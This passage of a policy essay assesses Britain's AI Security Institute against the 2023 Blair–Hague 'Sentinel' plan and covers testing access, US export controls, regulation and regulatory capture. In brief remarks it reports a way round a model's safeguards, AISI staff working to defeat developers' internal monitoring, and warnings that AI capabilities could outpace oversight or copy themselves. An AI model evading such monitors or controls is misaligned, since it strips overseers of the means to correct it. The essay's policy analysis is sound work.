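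On 12 June 2026 the American government showed how easily a third party could interrupt the arrangement when it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then switched the models off for all its customers. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the official letter gave no details of the national security concern, but that the company understood the government had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. AISI was among the organisations that had tested those safeguards before the launch.

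Coleman and Lawrence write in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an essay for the Centre for British Progress, that the controls cut AISI off. This is likely under the terms of the order, since AISI's British staff are foreign nationals under American law. Washington lifted the controls after almost three weeks. On 1 July, Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Anthropic still had not learned the reason for them.

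In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. The two episodes expose different weaknesses, because a British law could require a company to submit its models for testing but could not make the American government let them leave the United States. Sentinel would have had the same difficulty, since the leading developers were already mostly American in 2023.

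Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to gain leverage by offering what Washington and AI companies need. They propose expanding AISI's biology laboratory, developing technology to verify any future agreement to slow AI development, and offering favourable terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access to models. But in their own example, AISI's skill won it early access to Mythos, and it still lost access within hours when Washington intervened. A contract with Anthropic would not have bound the president either, though a company with expensive data centres in Britain might have lobbied harder to have the controls lifted.

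### The move to the centre of government

In July 2026 Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. He also set up the 2026 AI Taskforce, a different body from the 2023 taskforce. It is meant to direct the government's AI strategy and get public services to use AI (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. Ollie Ilott, one of AISI's founding directors, runs it day to day.

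Blair and Hague had wanted the lead of the original taskforce to report to the prime minister, and Vallance now has that access. But his job is to spread AI through the economy and the public sector, whereas AISI's is to find out what can go wrong with it. Having both jobs in one office should help AISI's findings reach the people who decide what the government buys. It could also make AISI's criticism of a system less welcome if the 2026 AI Taskforce is keen to adopt that system.

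AISI's directors soon made use of their closeness to the prime minister. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne published the transcript. In the first, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. In the second, which was their conclusion, they wrote that they believed AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" on the current course, though they again stressed their uncertainty.

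The letter comes close to the kind of forecasting that Blair and Hague imagined Sentinel doing. The passages Burnham read out give no date, whereas Sentinel was supposed to judge whether superintelligence was likely within two years. The vaguer warning was probably easier to defend, and the government still acted on it. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

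### The objection that evaluations come too late

Phillips had doubted in 2023 that testing would be enough. In his Spectator article he complained that AI companies evaluated their own models, with partners of their choosing, and only after building them. This had some benefits, he wrote, but it did nothing to slow the race between companies and gave outsiders no oversight of what they were building. He wanted an independent body to assess the risks before the next generation of models was released. He also suggested limits on the computing power used in training, "kill switches" for advanced models, and an international laboratory to develop AI instead of a single company.

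His article appeared in the issue of 28 October, two days after Sunak announced the plan for AISI, so his main target was the companies. AISI addresses part of his complaint, because its testers work for the public and have no product to sell, but it does not resolve the problem of timing, because it can examine only models that companies have already trained. The government also said in 2023 that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. Sentinel would have faced much the same criticism, since evaluating companies' models was central to the plan Phillips helped to write.

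Even so, there is a good case for AISI's approach. Researchers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a regulator trying to stop a dangerous model at the planning stage would have little evidence to act on. Because models arrive in a series, testing one can also give warning about later ones. When AISI found in April 2026 that Mythos could complete a simple network attack, companies had some months to improve their defences before GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a much harder network. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected evaluations to serve as an early warning, which they have done for cyber attacks, and had never claimed that they could prove a system safe.

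The directors' letter nevertheless makes Phillips's objection stronger than it was in 2023. If companies use unreleased models to build the next ones, a model can affect development well before the public sees it, and a test shortly before release may miss the most dangerous period. AISI has begun to work on this. In July 2026 it described how its staff were trying to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, and in October it set out the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed. This work brings its scientists closer to the point when a model first becomes risky, but only at companies that choose to give them access.

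## The plan for Sentinel to guide British and international regulation

AISI can report that a model is dangerous, but nobody has a legal duty to act on the report. Blair and Hague wanted testing and rule-making to go together. They summarised this idea as "regulation is research; research is regulation" and thought it had barely featured in public debate.

### Rules that depend on experiments

Blair and Hague expected rules for AI to change as experiments revealed more about it. For example, a law might forbid the release of any model that can break into an ordinary company's network. Someone would have to choose the network and decide how many attempts the model gets and how much computing power it may use on each. AISI has found that models solve harder tasks with more computing power, so the same model could pass the test in January and fail in June if the June test allowed it more. The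 regulator would have to revise the test, and would need people who run experiments to do so sensibly.

Deciding which models to examine raises the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act singles out models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, while a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set the threshold ten times higher. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) called such thresholds an imperfect proxy for risk, partly because somebody could train a small model for a harmful purpose. It recommended leaving them out of the main legislation so that departments and expert bodies could update them. This is probably the most workable form of the 2023 idea, because companies would know their basic duties before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and the tests could still change.

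The slogan suits other parts of regulation less well. A law that makes companies report accidents, or that protects employees who speak out, does not have to wait for better science. Experiments also cannot settle how much risk the public should accept. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. The committee wanted ministers, who answer to Parliament, to define it on scientific advice. The second half of the slogan is also weaker than the first, because research does not bind anyone until someone with legal power acts on it.

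### From good practice to compulsory tests

Sentinel would begin by encouraging good practice in the leading laboratories, while Britain broadly followed American standards. In the "medium term", which Blair and Hague did not define, the government would set up a British regulator to work alongside Sentinel. Within five years, or by June 2028 if counted from the report's publication, Sentinel would form "the international regulatory function across the AI ecosystem".

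Blair and Hague hoped that Britain would attract start-ups by having fewer rules than the EU and a regulator that understood the technology better. They suggested two possible ways to make companies take part in Sentinel. International legislation could make membership compulsory for companies above a certain size. Member governments could also refuse to buy any model above a certain level of capability until its developer had run Sentinel's evaluations.

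The purchasing rule would be much easier to introduce, because a government can set conditions on what it buys without a treaty. Companies would also have more reason to comply as more countries joined. But the rule would cover only sales to governments, so a company could still release an untested model to the public. Compulsory membership would close that gap for large companies, but it would miss a small firm that adapted a freely available model for something dangerous.

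Blair and Hague did not expect Sentinel to produce international agreement by itself. They wanted ministers to seek loose principles that every country, including China, could accept, and then enforceable standards shared by the major economic blocs. A United Nations framework would deal with the most urgent dangers and might ban some capabilities outright, such as the ability of an AI to copy itself from computer to computer like a virus.

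### The comparisons with CERN and the atomic agency

Sentinel had two very different models, CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). European governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of physics experiments that none could easily afford alone. The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. Blair and Hague covered both in a single sentence, so it would be unfair to hold them to every detail of the comparison.

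A CERN for AI would need a joint budget, a large shared stock of computing power and scientists on loan from its members. Physicists have to go to CERN to use the best machines in their field, but in AI, companies own the best equipment and models and would not need the shared laboratory. CERN's founding convention also requires it to publish its results and forbids military work, whereas Sentinel would keep some of its tests secret and study weapons.

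A defender could reply that the useful lesson of CERN is how to pool scarce experts. Several governments that each employ ten good testers might learn more by putting them in one building, and could do so cheaply. That is a good argument for a joint testing laboratory, but it does little to justify the more expensive parts of the Sentinel plan.

An AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would need a treaty giving inspectors a right of entry, and it would need something they could inspect. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal uranium and plutonium, and they treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. A model's weights are harder to control because they are a file that anyone with access can copy. Advanced chips and large data centres are easier to find, and Blair and Hague wanted computing providers to check who their biggest customers were. Inspectors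 could therefore learn that somebody was building a powerful model, but they could do very little once copies had spread. This is why the business committee worries about Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights.

The political difficulty is greater. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so an AI treaty with the same rules would exempt the countries that most needed inspecting.

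The IAEA's admirers can answer some objections. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, but governments still value it because inspections make cheating slower and riskier. It also runs its own laboratories and promotes peaceful nuclear technology, so one organisation can do both research and inspection. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force thirteen years after the IAEA was founded, and Blair and Hague allowed five years for a technology that changes much faster.

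Governments have so far built something looser than either model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network of AI safety institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count bodies like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say Britain often helped set them up. In 2024 TBI wanted such institutes to warn each other of risks and to accept each other's tests, which would save money and reduce how many governments handled a company's secrets.

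The network shows that other countries were willing to follow Britain's example, as Blair and Hague had predicted, but it has no shared laboratory and no right to inspect companies. A treaty is still at an early stage. Alongside its November report, the business committee asked for evidence on how Britain might secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. Even if governments agreed on a convention that year, they would have only months to ratify it and hire inspectors before June 2028.

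### Dependence on the companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. It can happen without bribery. A scientist who needs a company's next model may soften the report on its last one, and someone who has spent a career in AI companies may share their views about which risks matter. Sentinel would have faced both problems, because it would have relied on companies for models and for many of its staff. Blair and Hague knew of the danger and wanted a code of conduct for experts on loan from industry, but insisted that it must not be onerous.

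In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as companies raced to dominate the market, according to SCL, the Society for Computers and Law. A more specific worry arose in 2026, when Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, the agency whose freedoms Blair and Hague wanted for Sentinel. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the conflict might be too serious to resolve by having him stand aside from particular decisions. The letter does not allege that Clifford influenced any decision, but it does show that only a few people move between the top of British AI policy and the companies, and that the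 state can be casual about the overlap.

A legal right to test models would mean that the laboratory no longer had to please companies to get them, and a separate regulator could check the laboratory's conclusions before acting on them. These safeguards look more promising than keeping industry scientists away from the regulator, which would force officials to rely on the companies' own claims about what their models can do.

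TBI's 2024 paper also recommended separation, but for a different reason. TBI wanted Parliament to make AISI an independent body in law, with limited political control, and warned that the government had promised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation the same status but never granted it. AISI would monitor whether companies kept their safety commitments and publish its findings, but it would not enforce the commitments, because it would lose industry's trust if it became a regulator. Four of the paper's nine outside contributors worked for Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI, although the paper notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

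The argument about trust has a weakness. TBI suggested that, until regulators' responsibilities were clear, ministers might penalise companies using AISI's evidence. Separating AISI from ministers may protect its judgement from political pressure, but it will not preserve companies' goodwill if AISI's findings lead to fines.

The paper never mentions Sentinel and keeps only some of the 2023 plan. Its role for AISI is broadly consistent with that plan, under which Sentinel would advise a British regulator without becoming one. Blair and Hague had recommended setting up a regulator, whereas TBI now said that one "may eventually be needed". TBI also dropped the idea that a British laboratory would grow into an international regulator, and advised the government to be realistic about its bargaining power and to align with American and European rules. Spending already heavily favoured research,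 with £400 million promised to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to build up existing regulators' ability to deal with AI.

### The missing AI bill and the European alternative

TBI was responding to a bill that the new Labour government was drafting in 2024. According to press reports at the time, the bill would have turned companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and made AISI an arm's-length body. Sixteen companies had promised at the Seoul summit to assess their models' risks and set limits on how much risk they would tolerate. By December 2025 the bill looked very unlikely to go ahead, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed this, according to Influence Online's *December AI policy update* (2025). Ministers intended to deal with some harms through the Online Safety Act instead.

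*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the government declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but was "exploring" narrower measures. The same month, the Guardian reported that government work on compulsory testing before release had lapsed. In October, however, ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The business committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would assess the protections proposed for the bill, including companies' processes for safety testing and reporting incidents.

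The clause would create a power to inspect companies, which ministers could leave unused for years, but would not require every developer to have its model tested before release. Still, it would bring Britain closer to the compulsory access that Blair and Hague hoped for than anything in the voluntary system does.

The European Commission has had such powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Blair and Hague had advised Britain to diverge from the EU's approach, which they feared would favour large firms and drive away investment. They also doubted that Europe had enough frontier researchers to lead a project like Sentinel. Britain has a well-tested team of evaluators, but it lacks the Commission's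 legal power and must ask companies for permission. The Commission's powers will be much less useful if it cannot hire people able to use them.

### Whether Britain should have a frontier AI regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks that AISI's work is too far removed from regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's proposal for a dedicated regulator that could demand access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they cause harm. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a new body to oversee the entire AI supply chain. The argument for a regulator is strongest where AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, because at present the company can release it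 anyway.

Ministers have been more cautious. Burnham has set out four principles, including independent verification, but has not committed to a new law (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a legal duty to test models before release. He argued that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (quoted in Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

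Reynolds is right that Parliament cannot control what companies train in California or Shanghai, but it can set conditions for models sold in Britain, as Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, replied. Those conditions would do little about a model that escaped from a foreign laboratory, but they would do more to address one that British criminals could rent for a few pounds.

The threat of lost access applies both to British businesses' supply of finished models and to AISI's early access to unreleased ones. A developer that withdrew its finished models would lose its British customers, though it would lose more by leaving the EU, which has over six times as many people. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials fear that a new regulator would endanger AISI's early access. The fear is reasonable because companies grant this access voluntarily.

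However, Britain lost pre-release access to new models in 2026 even though it had not created a regulator. The American government had asked developers not to share the models with AISI, and reversed the request by October, according to a Telegraph report covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The voluntary system is therefore a weaker argument against regulation than Reynolds suggests.

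TBI expected a regulator to take several years to establish, and the regulator would compete with AISI for the same few specialists. Parliament could begin with duties for companies that need neither a new organisation nor settled testing methods, such as reporting serious incidents to an existing regulator and giving AISI access to any model they intend to sell in Britain. It could add conditions for release later, once evaluators were confident enough in their tests to defend them in court.
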